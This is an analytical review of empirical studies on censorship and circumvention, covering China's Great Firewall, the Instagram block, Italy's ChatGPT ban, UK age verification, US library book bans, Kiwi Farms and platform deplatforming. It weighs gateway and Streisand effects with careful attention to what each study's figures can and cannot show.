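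Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what people do when getting round censorship takes hardly any effort. They gave university students in Beijing free tools for reaching websites that the Great Firewall blocks, then followed them for 18 months. Chen and Yang (2018), in a draft of the same article, report that 1,807 undergraduates completed the first survey in November 2015. Of these, 331 already used such tools, so the researchers kept them apart as a benchmark. They randomly assigned the other 1,476 to four groups:

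| Group | Free access | Encouragement to read foreign news | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No | 185 |
| Encouragement only | No | Yes | 328 |
| Access only | Yes | No | 313 |
| Access and encouragement | Yes | Yes | 650 |

The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. For the first two months of encouragement, students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and pointed out how differently they covered sensitive events. For the last two, they could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which the Firewall blocked. The server recorded which foreign sites the students with access visited and for how long.

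Only 55 percent of the access-only group activated the tool. The students hadn't simply overlooked the offer, because 86 percent of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service, sent to them in the same way, activated it within a week. About 27 percent of the students who activated the censorship tool then made little use of it. Among those who did use it regularly, fewer than 5 percent visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. Multiplying these shares gives

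0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05 ≈ 0.02,

so fewer than about one in 50 of the students who received free access became regular readers of blocked news.

The active users in this group spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but the sites they used most were Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Some may have read political news there, but encryption kept the researchers from seeing individual pages. Chen and Yang think the students probably read little of it, because they didn't spend more time on foreign sites when sensitive stories broke.

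Fear doesn't seem to explain the lack of interest. The students knew that the server logged their browsing, yet 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used the tool to visit pornographic sites at least once. But students willing to risk embarrassment might still fear political danger. The quizzes are better evidence, since a frightened student would be unlikely to open a banned newspaper for $2.50.

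The newsletters alone had almost no effect on reading, but the quizzes increased it. While the quizzes ran, students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. Many kept reading after the payments stopped. Over the rest of the study, the group with access and encouragement spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than the access-only group, counting students who never activated the tool as zero. When the free subscription ran out, about 23 percent of the encouraged group paid to renew it at a reduced price.

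Students in the encouraged group also knew more about censored events, and their trust in the central government was 21.3 percent lower than that of students who hadn't been reading foreign news. In the North Carolina experiments, losing a tape was enough to shift opinions, but the Beijing students, who had lived with censorship for years, changed their views only after reading some of the censored material. Students who received the encouragement without the access barely changed, so the newsletters can't explain the shift.

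Chen and Yang's main explanation is that students had underestimated foreign news and learned its value by reading it, although habit may also have played a part. Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." More than 99 percent of the students knew about internet censorship at the start, so many must have known that the government blocked foreign newspapers without concluding that the newspapers were worth reading. This is evidence against the idea that censorship draws attention to what it hides, at least when a censor blocks whole newspapers and nobody can tell which article was the target.

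These results are compatible with the earlier experiments. Worchel and colleagues took away a tape that students had expected to hear a moment later. Chen and Yang instead opened access to sites that the government had mostly blocked years before, so there was little reason to expect reactance in their experiment. It shows how few people will look for blocked news when the block is old and access costs little, but it can't show whether demand would have been even lower if the government had never blocked the sites.

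The study provides one of the few measurements of how information spreads once somebody has it. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about the event correctly. Chen and Yang put this figure into a model of the student population and found that the news wouldn't reach most students, because so few read it to begin with, but that it would if every student received both access and encouragement. Their data covered only roommates, so they may have missed what students told other friends.

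It is hard to say how far the results apply beyond these students. Most came from one of China's top universities, and 24 percent of the original sample dropped out before the final survey, although at similar rates across the groups. Chen and Yang have put their data in a public archive, so other researchers can check the analysis, but only a new experiment could show whether older or less educated people would behave the same way.

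One event during the study looked more like an ordinary Streisand effect. In April 2016 the Great Firewall blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of repressive policies by China's top leaders. Chen and Yang report that students who noticed the block spent significantly more time on the magazine. This part of the study wasn't randomised, and those students may already have been its keenest readers. The coverage itself may also have attracted them. Still, the block was new and aimed at a single magazine, and these students already had a way round the Firewall.

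## When governments block whole websites

Most of the Beijing students who ignored Chen and Yang's free tool had never regularly read foreign newspapers. By contrast, many Instagram users in mainland China had used the app the day before the government blocked it on 29 September 2014. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, treated the block as a natural experiment. Instagram lost about half of its active users in mainland China, but the block also seems to have led millions of people to bypass the Great Firewall. Some of them then read about subjects that the government had hidden for years.

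### Counting people who got round the Instagram block

Protests over Hong Kong's electoral system had begun three days before the block. The Chinese government was reportedly worried that pictures of police using tear gas on the protesters would reach the mainland through Instagram. To keep using the app, people on the mainland needed a virtual private network (VPN), a tool that routes their traffic through a computer in another country. VPNs weren't illegal to use, but finding one took some effort and often money.

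VPN users are hard to count because a VPN disguises where they are. Hobbs and Roberts instead used the location tags that some people attach to their posts. If nobody in Chengdu can open Instagram without a VPN, anyone who posts on it with a Chengdu tag must be using one. They collected 419,279 tagged posts from September and October 2014, in randomly chosen map squares that held about a quarter of the mainland's population.

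An average of 6,368 different people a day posted in this sample before the block, and 3,376 afterwards, or 53 percent of the earlier figure. The Firewall doesn't cover Hong Kong, and the number of people posting to Instagram there stayed about the same, so the drop on the mainland wasn't part of a wider decline.

To estimate how many people 3,376 daily posters represent, Hobbs and Roberts multiplied by 4 because they had sampled a quarter of the population, by 40 because roughly one post in 40 carries a tag, and by 30 because roughly one user in 30 posts on a given day:

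3,376 × 4 × 40 × 30 ≈ 16 million.

This is a rough estimate. If one post in 20 carries a tag, the estimate is 8 million, but under the researchers' most extreme assumptions it ranges from about 160,000 to 30 million. The share of users lost is more reliable, because it depends only on people who tag their posts having reacted to the block much as everyone else did.

Some of the people who kept using Instagram may already have had a VPN, but the download charts suggest that many didn't. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth the next day. Four of the ten most downloaded free productivity apps on 29 September were VPNs, up from none the day before. The people who kept using Instagram had also received more likes and comments before the block than those who stopped, which suggests that they had more to lose.

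### From photographs to blocked politics

A VPN that opens Instagram opens every other blocked site too. Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years, both peaked in the download charts on the day of the Instagram block. In the researchers' sample of tagged tweets, the rate at which people on the mainland created new Twitter accounts jumped by more than 600 percent. The new users differed from the people who had been getting round the Firewall before:

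| | Existing Twitter users in China | Users who joined on 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred language is Chinese | 39% | 80% |
| Preferred language is English | 49% | 18% |
| Located in Beijing or Shanghai | About 30% | 15% |
| Tweets mentioning Hong Kong politics (first ten per user) | 3% | 1% |

Almost 80 percent of the accounts that the new users followed first belonged to entertainers or were related to the arts or sport. One new user wrote that they had been looking for a replacement for Instagram, tried Twitter and found Justin Bieber there. But by their second day, the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Some also followed the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* and *Apple Daily*, a Hong Kong newspaper that was highly critical of the mainland government.

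Wikipedia page views provide some evidence of what people read. In 2014 the Firewall blocked only certain political pages of the Chinese-language edition. Views of those pages rose by about 160,000 on the day of the block compared with the week before. Many of the biggest gains that day were on pages related to the Hong Kong protests. The next day they included pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, past Chinese leaders, and the list of websites that China blocks. Hobbs and Roberts argue that long-time VPN users would have read about these topics long before, so the extra readers were probably new to VPNs. The figures cover Chinese-language readers worldwide, though, so they don't show how many of the extra views came from the mainland.

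The protests could also explain some of this. Hobbs and Roberts point out that Twitter use didn't rise in Hong Kong, but people there had uncensored news and didn't need Twitter to follow the protests. Someone on the mainland who wanted the same news would have needed a VPN whether or not the government had blocked Instagram. The timing is better evidence that the block mattered. Mainland Twitter use barely changed during the first two days of the protests, then rose by 30 percent on the day of the block. That day, 3 percent of tweets from China mentioned Instagram, three times the usual share. The block therefore probably led to most of the new accounts, but the protests may have had more to do with what people read once they were past the Firewall.

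Hobbs and Roberts later checked whether the political interest lasted. After the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, they looked up when the people discussing his death on Twitter had joined the site. About three times as many had joined in the week of the Instagram block as in an average week in the two months before. Since sign-ups had risen about sixfold, people who joined during the block were roughly half as likely to be discussing Liu three years later as those who joined before it. This estimate is rough because the sixfold rise describes the days right after the block, while the Liu figure covers a whole week.

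### Why this was a gateway effect

The block reduced the number of people using Instagram, whereas a Streisand effect would have increased it. Hobbs and Roberts introduced the term "gateway effect" for what happened instead. People got VPNs because they were in the habit of using Instagram, and they didn't need to be angry about the block or curious about what it was meant to hide.

Hobbs and Roberts set out the reasoning in a small model borrowed from the economics of crime. If we leave out punishment, which VPN users in China didn't face, and assume that benefits simply add up, a person starts using a VPN when

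I > C + F,

where I is the value to that person of everything behind the Firewall, C is the running cost of the VPN in money and slow loading, and F is the one-off trouble of finding a VPN and learning to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman values foreign news at 2, that C is 1 and that F is 5. She doesn't bother with a VPN, because 2 is less than 6. The government then blocks Instagram, which she values at 9, so I rises to 11 and she gets one. From then on she only has to cover the running cost, and the news alone is worth more than that. She might keep the VPN for the news even if Instagram came back, although the block hasn't made her like either of them any more than before.

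The finding that access fell applies to Instagram as a whole. The government may have been targeting a set of photographs from Hong Kong, but nobody has measured how many people on the mainland saw them, or how many would have seen them without the block. People who stayed on Instagram could still look at the photographs, and some may have realized from the block that there was something to look for. The block could therefore have caused a Streisand effect for a few pictures even though Instagram lost half its users.

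Hobbs and Roberts also don't claim that the block was a mistake. For the government, halving Instagram's active users during a protest may have been worth a later increase in VPN use. VPN providers began reporting disruption in November 2014, and by January the government had reportedly upgraded the Firewall. In the model, these changes raise C and F and push the least committed users out again. Hobbs and Roberts couldn't establish that the crackdown was a response to the new VPN users, but Twitter sign-ups from China fell at roughly the same time.

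### Is censorship futile?

In *Resistance Censorship is Futile* (2014), Zubair Nabi, a researcher at IBM in Ireland, studied several website blocks in Pakistan and Turkey. He concluded that censorship had failed to restrict access and had made the censored material more popular.

Nabi measured access using rankings from Alexa, a company that estimated websites' popularity from the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. Pakistan blocked YouTube indefinitely in September 2012, and Nabi argued that the site's ranking was unaffected because it stayed among the country's top 11 websites. But in his figures, YouTube ranked fourth in Pakistan in September 2011, ninth in May 2013 and eleventh in July 2014. A ranking also doesn't show how many visits a site lost. The most popular sites may be so far ahead of the rest that one of them could lose half its visitors and drop only a few places.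 On the other hand, Alexa may have counted Pakistanis who used a VPN as visitors from another country, which would make the ranking understate how many still watched YouTube.

The Turkish rankings fit Nabi's argument better. YouTube rose from eighth place in April 2009 to fifth in February 2010, during a block that lasted 30 months. It was third by September 2011, almost a year after the block ended. Nabi had no ranking from before the block, so it isn't clear how high YouTube would have ranked without it.

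Nabi measured the popularity of the censored material mainly through Google searches. Pakistan blocked YouTube for a few days in February 2008 over *Fitna*, a controversial film whose trailer had appeared on the site in January, and searches for the title in Pakistan peaked after the block. In Turkey, searches for "Haramzadeler", an anonymous account active since December 2013 that was publishing recordings about government corruption, peaked after the government blocked SoundCloud in January 2014. Nabi also found that one YouTube video, an alleged conversation between the Turkish prime minister and a property developer posted in February 2014, drew most of its views in March, after the government had blocked the site.

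In each case the government was reacting to a scandal that was already growing, so interest might have peaked when it did even without the block. Several other countries also blocked YouTube over *Fitna*, which would have kept the film in the news. For two later blocks in Pakistan, Nabi accepted that he couldn't tell whether the censorship had caused the interest or the reverse, because the upload and the block fell in the same week. He also warned that one video was too little to generalise from and that his Alexa rankings had long gaps. His evidence is compatible with a Streisand effect for the leaked recordings but can't establish one, and it doesn't support the claim that blocking is futile.

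Hobbs and Roberts's figures are a good test of Nabi's claim, though they mention him only in passing, as an example of scholars who dismiss censorship altogether. A block that removes 47 percent of an app's active users isn't futile, even if millions of people get round it. The older block on Twitter had a far larger effect. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that before September 2014, about 0.026 percent of internet users in mainland China tweeted on a given day. In Hong Kong the share was 1.7 percent, about 65 times as high. Mainland users also had popular Chinese alternatives, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the Firewall, but if blocking were futile, the two figures should be much closer.

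### A surge without a new block

People may also start getting round old blocks when the government hasn't added a new one. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) covers the months around the lockdown of Wuhan on 23 January 2020. By then, China had been blocking Twitter for more than ten years and all of Chinese-language Wikipedia for nearly five.

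The number of people in China posting tagged tweets in Chinese rose 40 percent right after the lockdown began and later settled about 10 percent above its pre-lockdown level. If China had 3.2 million Twitter users, as an outside estimate suggests, the lasting increase would mean about 320,000 new users. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number of people posting these tweets doubled and was still double a month later. Daily views of Chinese-language Wikipedia rose from 12.8 million in December to 14.7 million between mid-February and the end of April.

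The new readers didn't only read about the virus. Compared with followers from Hong Kong, people on the mainland disproportionately followed foreign news organisations, independent Chinese journalists and activists, while entertainers saw no such increase. About nine in ten of these new followers still followed accounts of that kind a year later. On Wikipedia, views of the political pages that the Firewall had individually blocked before 2015 grew 15 percent more than views of other Chinese-language pages, and views of pages about past Chinese leaders grew 42 percent more.

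Chang and colleagues attribute this to censorship because readers in countries with uncensored Wikipedia didn't turn to unrelated political subjects in the same way. Their comparison supports this only in part. Relative to other pages, views of past leaders fell in Persian and Russian but rose by 21 percent in German and 17 percent in Italian. Some interest in former leaders may just come from worried people being stuck at home. Censorship would then explain why the Chinese increase was larger, but not the whole increase.

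A frightening or exciting event can lead people to bypass the Firewall even without a new block, as in the COVID-19 figures, which Roberts's account of friction allows for. Governments often impose blocks during such events, so some of the new VPN users in the 2014 Instagram case may have wanted news rather than access to Instagram.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

With a day's notice, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban to study how people adapt to losing a tool they use for work.

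The study followed 8,193 programmers on the code-sharing website GitHub. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France, where ChatGPT was still available. A difference-in-differences analysis compared the Monday and Tuesday before Italy's ChatGPT ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing a finished version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent, which the study reports as a 50 percent drop in output. The drop had disappeared by the Wednesday.

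The headline overstates the size and certainty of the effect. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined four measures of output in two groups of programmers and found a significant fall only in this measure for this group. Later studies of the same ban disagree about its effect on work. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate 8.7 percent fall in Italian programmers' productivity, while *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports an initial rise in output and quality among less experienced users.

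The evidence that people looked for a way round the ban is stronger. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without the ban, a method called synthetic control. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points above this estimate on a scale of relative interest, which is not the same as a 52 percent rise in searches. The gap closed over the next three days. Ordinary use of Tor, free software that hides where a user is connecting from, hardly changed. But the number of people connecting through Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for a website to recognise and refuse, rose by about 9 percent over the week.

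Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers lost two days finding a way around the ban and then went back to normal. This fits the pattern of searches, but they couldn't see who was using ChatGPT, so they don't know how many searchers succeeded. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* adds that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, which would have kept some people from using these tools where they most needed ChatGPT.

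People who get round a ban also make it harder to measure its effect. *Beyond Code* explains that researchers count every Italian as someone who lost access, including those who kept access through a VPN, so the average effect comes out too small. If half of the programmers had carried on as before, the 8.7 percent fall would mean a fall of about 17 percent for the other half.

Nobody has published a count of ChatGPT's Italian users during the ban, so we can't say whether there was a Streisand effect. A gateway effect would have been unlikely because Italy has no equivalent of the Great Firewall, and an Italian who installed a VPN to reach ChatGPT would have found little else that had been blocked.

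### Age checks in the United Kingdom

The most recent large case involves age checks rather than an outright block. Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required websites to check users' ages to keep children away from pornography and some other harmful material. Adults can still get in by scanning their face, uploading an identity document or using a payment card, but many would rather not. A VPN lets them skip the check by making them appear to be abroad.

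Proton VPN announced that British sign-ups had jumped by more than 1,400 percent within minutes of the UK's age verification law taking effect, according to Tom's Guide's *Major VPN provider sees a huge spike in sign ups*. The technology site Cybernews, cited in Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month*, counted over two million British VPN downloads in August 2025 and close to 800,000 a month by April 2026, still well above the level before the law.

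Continued use rose much less. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that the number of daily VPN app users temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million, then fell to 900,000 by November, as reported in BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026). The doubling implies about 750,000 daily users before the law, so the November figure was still around 150,000, or a fifth, higher.

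The figures are compatible because they measure different things. The 1,400 percent jump compares one company's sign-ups over a short time with its usual number, however small. Download counts can include the same person several times, and people who try an app once and delete it. There were more than two million downloads in August alone, but even at the peak, daily use had risen by only about 750,000, so most of those downloads can't have produced a new daily user. But daily figures miss people who turn on a VPN once a week, so the lasting change in behaviour may be larger than a fifth.

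Traffic to pornography sites also fell, but it is unclear by how much. The Independent reported that Pornhub, one of the largest, lost 31 percent of its unique visitors in a month. Pornhub claimed a fall of 77 percent since July, according to TechRadar's *The age verification effect*. Both figures may overstate the loss because British visitors who use a VPN appear to be in another country. Pornhub also has a commercial reason to stress the damage.

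Some of the missing visitors probably went to sites that don't check ages. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) describes sharp declines in traffic at many of the sites that introduced checks and growth at some that hadn't. The law's supporters can't count this displacement as a success, because the visitors who moved still see pornography without proving their age. But many people accepted the checks. Across 32 services, users completed more than 69 million checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

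The law was meant to protect children, but it isn't clear that they caused the rise in VPN use. In *New research from Childnet shows that the 'surge' in VPN use*, Cawthorne (2025) reported that 23 percent of the young people in a survey by the charity Childnet had started using a VPN in the previous three months. About as many, 21 percent, had started a year earlier, so Childnet concluded that children hadn't caused the spike. BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the government in May 2026. A quarter had used a VPN at some point, but only 7 percent of all the children said they used one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. Children more often avoided age checks in simpler ways, such as giving a false date of birth, and 53 percent said they had chosen a site, app or game to avoid a check. Both surveys relied on self-reporting, and some children may not have admitted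 what they did.

### Suddenness, habit and substitutes

Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked material is hard to replace and the government is unlikely to punish people for getting round the block. Their study covers one block, so it can't test these conditions separately. They contrast Instagram with Google, which was slow in China for years before it was blocked outright in 2014, so its users had time to leave gradually. But those users could also switch to Baidu, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two cases came from the slower pace.

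Britain's age checks were hardly a surprise, since Parliament had passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, yet people rushed to sign up for VPNs only when the checks appeared. This suggests that what matters is losing access from one day to the next, even after plenty of warning. In China, most of Google's users had already left before access disappeared that suddenly.

The evidence on habit is more consistent. People who had received the most likes and comments on Instagram were the most likely to stay on it, while Chen and Yang's students, who had no such habit, mostly stayed away from blocked sites. An urgent need can have the same effect as habit, as it did in Wuhan. In either case, people wanted the material for reasons unrelated to the censorship, so these studies are weak evidence that suppression itself creates demand.

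People are less likely to get round a block if they can use a substitute for the blocked site, but this helps the government only if the substitute leaves out what the government wanted to restrict. A Chinese user who gives up Google for Baidu gets censored search results. A British teenager who leaves Pornhub for a site without age checks may never need a VPN, but can still watch pornography.

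## Measured removals of books, posts and online communities

Most removals are smaller than a national block. A school board takes a novel off its shelves, a social network deletes a post, or a company stops providing a service that a forum depends on. People can usually still find the material elsewhere. Researchers have counted library loans, visits and shares around several such removals. Some counts rose, some fell, and in one case they rose for a few days and then fell for months.

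### Twenty-five banned books

American school districts and public libraries began banning books in much larger numbers in 2021. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the bans changed what people read, using monthly loan figures from a company that supplies libraries with books and software. The figures covered 38 states from January 2021 to June 2022 and included 468 banned titles. The study left out books published before 2010, many of which had long been controversial or had become films, and books such as *How to Be an Antiracist*, whose loans had jumped because of the Black Lives Matter protests.

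The main analysis covers the 25 titles that libraries banned most often, each more than five times. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared them with 349 control titles on other subjects that had similar numbers of loans before the bans. They avoided controls about race or gender because the bans might have raised loans of those books too.

Libraries first banned the 25 books in different months, so the study uses a "staggered" difference-in-differences design. Each book counts as banned from the month after its first ban anywhere in the country, including in states where no library had banned it. The researchers looked at loans from four months before the first ban to six months after it. Spreading the start dates out makes it less likely that one event, such as the beginning of a school year, explains the result. In simplified form, the model is

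ln(loans) = title + state + month + β × B,

where B is 1 for a banned book after its first ban and 0 otherwise. The first three terms allow for the fact that some titles are always more popular, some states always lend more, and some months are busier everywhere. The estimate of β was 0.113. Since e^0.113 is about 1.12, loans of the banned books rose by about 12 percent relative to the controls.

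Loans of the two groups had moved in parallel before the bans. The result changed little when the researchers used control titles on the same subjects as the banned books or dropped each banned book in turn. When they gave the books false ban dates in early 2021, the effect disappeared.

Loans of the banned books rose by 11.2 percent in states without any bans, close to the 12.5 percent rise in states that had them. Readers in the states without bans hadn't lost access to anything, so reactance is an unlikely explanation there. They may have heard of the books for the first time. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think the effect was stronger where the bans took place, because another version of their analysis gives a rise of 34 percent. However, that version assumes a ban has no effect on other states, which the 11.2 percent rise contradicts.

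Loans rose by about 25 percent for books by authors who had written fewer books than the median author in the group, and hardly changed for books by more experienced authors. This also suggests that the bans worked as advertising, since readers already knew the established authors. Loans also rose by about 25 percent for books with above-median visibility on Twitter, and by almost nothing for the others. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers measured visibility partly after the bans, and people may tweet about a book because they have just borrowed it.

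Some of the new readers were children, whom most of these bans were meant to protect. At the Seattle Public Library, children's borrowing of the banned books rose by about 19 percent relative to other titles after bans elsewhere in the country. Most of this increase came from children who hadn't borrowed books about race or gender in the first half of 2021.

The estimated increase is larger when measured in loans rather than their logarithms, at 46 percent of a title's average before the ban, probably because a few large jumps then count for more. Loans may still understate demand, since libraries can lend only the copies they own. The books' Amazon sales ranks improved by 41 percent. A commercial calculator translates this into a rise from 90 to 360 copies a month, but the researchers don't know how the calculator works.

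### Local bans and national publicity

These bans were unusually likely to backfire because a school district can remove only its own copies, while news of the ban can reach the whole country. More people hear of the book, and nearly all of them can borrow it as easily as before.

The state figures can't show whether a ban worked in the district that imposed it. Suppose that libraries with bans used to account for 5 percent of a state's loans of a book and now lend none. For the state's total to rise by 12 percent, the other libraries would have to lend

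1.12 / 0.95 ≈ 1.18

times as many copies as they used to, or 18 percent more. The book would gain readers across the state even though no student in the district could borrow it from school. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues had no figures for individual libraries, and they warn that their results don't show what a nationwide ban would do.

The choice of books may also exaggerate the effect. The 25 titles were those that libraries banned most often over the year, but the analysis measures loans from each title's first ban. A book that became better known after its first ban was probably more likely to attract further objections. The list may therefore favour books whose loans were going to rise anyway. However, Twitter discussion of the books hadn't been growing before the first bans, so the bans don't seem to have been a reaction to rising popularity.

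Unlike the Star in Hagenbach and Koessler's model, a politician might gain from a ban that makes a book more popular. In a collection of campaign emails from 245 political accounts, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found that Republican candidates and committees had sent more than 90 percent of those about book bans. After the first ban in a state that had voted for Donald Trump in 2020, small donations to Republican candidates for the House of Representatives rose by about 30 percent relative to donations to their Democratic rivals. The researchers call this evidence descriptive because they can't show that the bans brought in the money.

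### The other 443 titles

The spotlight effect dominated only for the 25 books at the top of the list, although Ananthakrishnan said in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, Library Journal's summary of the research, that "the spotlight effect dominates". Loans of the other 443 banned titles rose by about 1 percent, which could easily be chance, and a true rise of more than about 3 percent is unlikely. Libraries had banned 80 percent of all 468 titles only in batches of eight or more, so few of these books got much attention of their own.

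In *Book bans in political context*, Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues (2024) studied the 2021–2022 school year, when school districts banned more books than in any previous year. They found that the bans had little effect on interest in the targeted books at state or national level, measured by either Google searches or sales (summarised by two of the researchers, Spoon and Langrock, in *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children’s Literature Featuring Diverse Characters and Authors*). Most of the books hadn't been popular before the bans. Spoon told the University of Colorado Boulder that she doubted many people knew about the bans, "because they are not reading them to begin with".

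The two studies mostly covered different books, which is why their results seem to conflict. Bans in 2021 and 2022 didn't noticeably change national interest in a typical title. A few titles that libraries banned repeatedly became famous for it and gained readers, so people who know only those titles will expect every ban to backfire.

Even with no change nationally, the bans may well have kept a book from a child who was likely to find it only in her school library. Her missing loan would be too small to see in national sales. Goncalves and colleagues concluded that the bans were mainly symbolic gestures to rally voters. They found that bans were more common in counties where the Republican majority had shrunk over the previous two decades than in nearby Republican strongholds.

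### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is an online forum whose members track and harass people, many of them transgender, autistic or disabled. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) examines what happened when technology companies tried to shut it down. In August 2022, a member falsely told the police in London, Ontario, that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a Twitter campaign calling on companies to drop the forum. Her main target was Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks meant to knock it offline by flooding it with traffic. Cloudflare first defended serving such customers, then withdrew its protection on 3 September.

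Google searches for the forum jumped to seven times their usual level, and traffic to its six web addresses roughly doubled on 4 September. (Elsewhere in their article, Vu and colleagues give the peak as 50 percent more visits and 85 percent more visitors.) The surge lasted only a few days. Posting fell by about 20 percent as soon as Cloudflare acted, although the forum was still available at a Russian address, so most of the extra visitors evidently came to read and not to post.

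Other companies then withdrew their services one after another. By 18 September none of the forum's addresses worked, including the one on the dark web, and the forum stayed offline for about a week. It came back on 27 September, went down for another week in October when a large network operator blocked it, and returned on 30 October. By the end of the year, posts, active users and traffic had all fallen to about half their earlier levels.

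While the forum was down, many members moved to its Telegram channels, which sometimes had more messages than the forum had posts before the outage. Most of them returned when the forum came back online. Activity on Lolcow Farm, its main rival, hardly changed. Lolcow Farm is a useful comparison because a general loss of interest in such forums would probably have affected both.

Two other figures in the study give a misleading impression of the change. Vu and colleagues report that about 87 percent of casual users left, but they counted everyone who had posted since 2013, so a person who posted once in 2014 and never again counts as having left because of the disruption. They also report that the disruption drew in many newcomers, 1,488 by the end of December, whose posts in their first two weeks were much more toxic than those of established members. But the forum gained about 1,900 posting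 members in the seven weeks before the Twitter campaign and fewer than that in the 17 weeks after Cloudflare's decision, so the publicity doesn't seem to have sped up recruitment, at least over the whole period.

The brief surge was small compared with the later loss. Suppose the forum normally received one unit of traffic a day, received two units a day for three days, and then settled at half a unit. It would gain three units during the surge and lose them again within six days. From 4 September to 31 December, a period of 119 days, the total would be

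3 × 2 + 116 × 0.5 = 64 units,

compared with 119 if nobody had tried to shut it down. That is a fall of 46 percent, even without allowing for the two weeks offline.

However, visits can fall while the number of people who see a forum rises. Someone who looks once out of curiosity adds to that number, and a regular who visits half as often doesn't reduce it. More people may have seen Kiwi Farms that autumn than would have without the campaign, which would be a Streisand effect in the strict sense even though its regular audience shrank. Whether the number of people who saw the forum or the size of its regular audience matters more depends on the aim. For the people the forum targeted, a crowd of curious readers was probably less of a threat than a core of committed members, about half of whom had stayed. Vu and colleagues had no data on whether offline harassment rose or fell.

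The fall may not have lasted either. Vu and colleagues say that the forum recovered from further attacks in 2023 and at some point regained its level of activity "before the interruption", but they don't make clear which interruption they mean. The forum then spent May to July of that year mainly on the dark web. Vu and colleagues suggest that shutting a forum down for good may require stopping the person who runs it, who can otherwise restore the content from a backup and look for new suppliers.

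### The Hunter Biden story

On 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter, based on material from a laptop. Twitter blocked users from posting links to the story, then reversed the decision. MIT Technology Review's *Twitter’s ban almost doubled attention for Biden misinformation* (2020) called the result a Streisand effect, and other outlets repeated the claim.

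The figures behind it came from Zignal Labs, which tracks what people share in the media and online. Mediaite's *Twitter Crackdown on Hunter Biden Story Caused Massive Spike in Interest* reported that shares of the story had risen from about 5,500 every 15 minutes to about 10,000 after Twitter's block. The Daily Wire, a conservative news site, gave the same figures but also quoted MIT Technology Review's warning that the surge "doesn’t necessarily mean the block caused the explosion in interest". Neither Mediaite's headline nor MIT Technology Review's reflects that warning.

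The increase has several other possible causes. The story was only hours old when Twitter acted, and stories like this often spread faster as politicians and broadcasters pick them up. Twitter may have blocked the link just as sharing was starting to accelerate. A count of shares before and after can't separate the effect of the block from these other causes. It is also unclear what Zignal counted as a share once Twitter stopped accepting the link.

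Even if the block caused the whole jump in shares, the jump didn't last long. Mediaite reported more than 352,000 shares between publication and the weekend. At 10,000 every 15 minutes, the story would have reached that total in under nine hours. Over three days, 352,000 shares averages about 1,200 every 15 minutes, far below the rate before the block. The block could still have increased the total, but the two rates aren't enough to tell by how much.

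Zignal found the opposite pattern after Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021. Mentions of election fraud fell from 2.5 million to 688,000 in the following week, according to The Next Web's *Trump’s Twitter ban led to a 73% drop in election fraud misinformation* (2021). But Trump's supporters had attacked the US Capitol the week before, on the day Congress met to certify the election result, so mentions would probably have fallen anyway. Facebook and other platforms had also banned him. These figures are no better evidence that suppression works than the *New York Post* figures are that it backfires, because both come from a simple before-and-after count in an extraordinary week.

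### Banned users and where they went

After the attack on the Capitol, Twitter also banned 70,000 users who had promoted misinformation. David Lazer, Kevin Esterling and colleagues studied the effects in *Nature* and, according to Lawfare, concluded that the bans reduced the spread of misinformation. This is better evidence than Zignal's totals because the researchers tracked individual users, including followers of the banned accounts. But the study covers only Twitter, and some of those users may have found the same claims elsewhere.

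Many banned users move to other platforms. Vu and colleagues review studies in which people banned from large platforms became more active on smaller ones, including Telegram and Gettr, a social network popular with the American right. In 2017, Reddit banned a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Two independent forums replaced it and grew quickly.

A user banned from a large site can post more on a smaller one and still reach fewer people. If the user posts twice as often but has one-twentieth as many followers, each follower sees more posts, but total views fall to a tenth of what they were. Studies that count only the posts on the new site can therefore make a ban look like a failure when far fewer people are reading.

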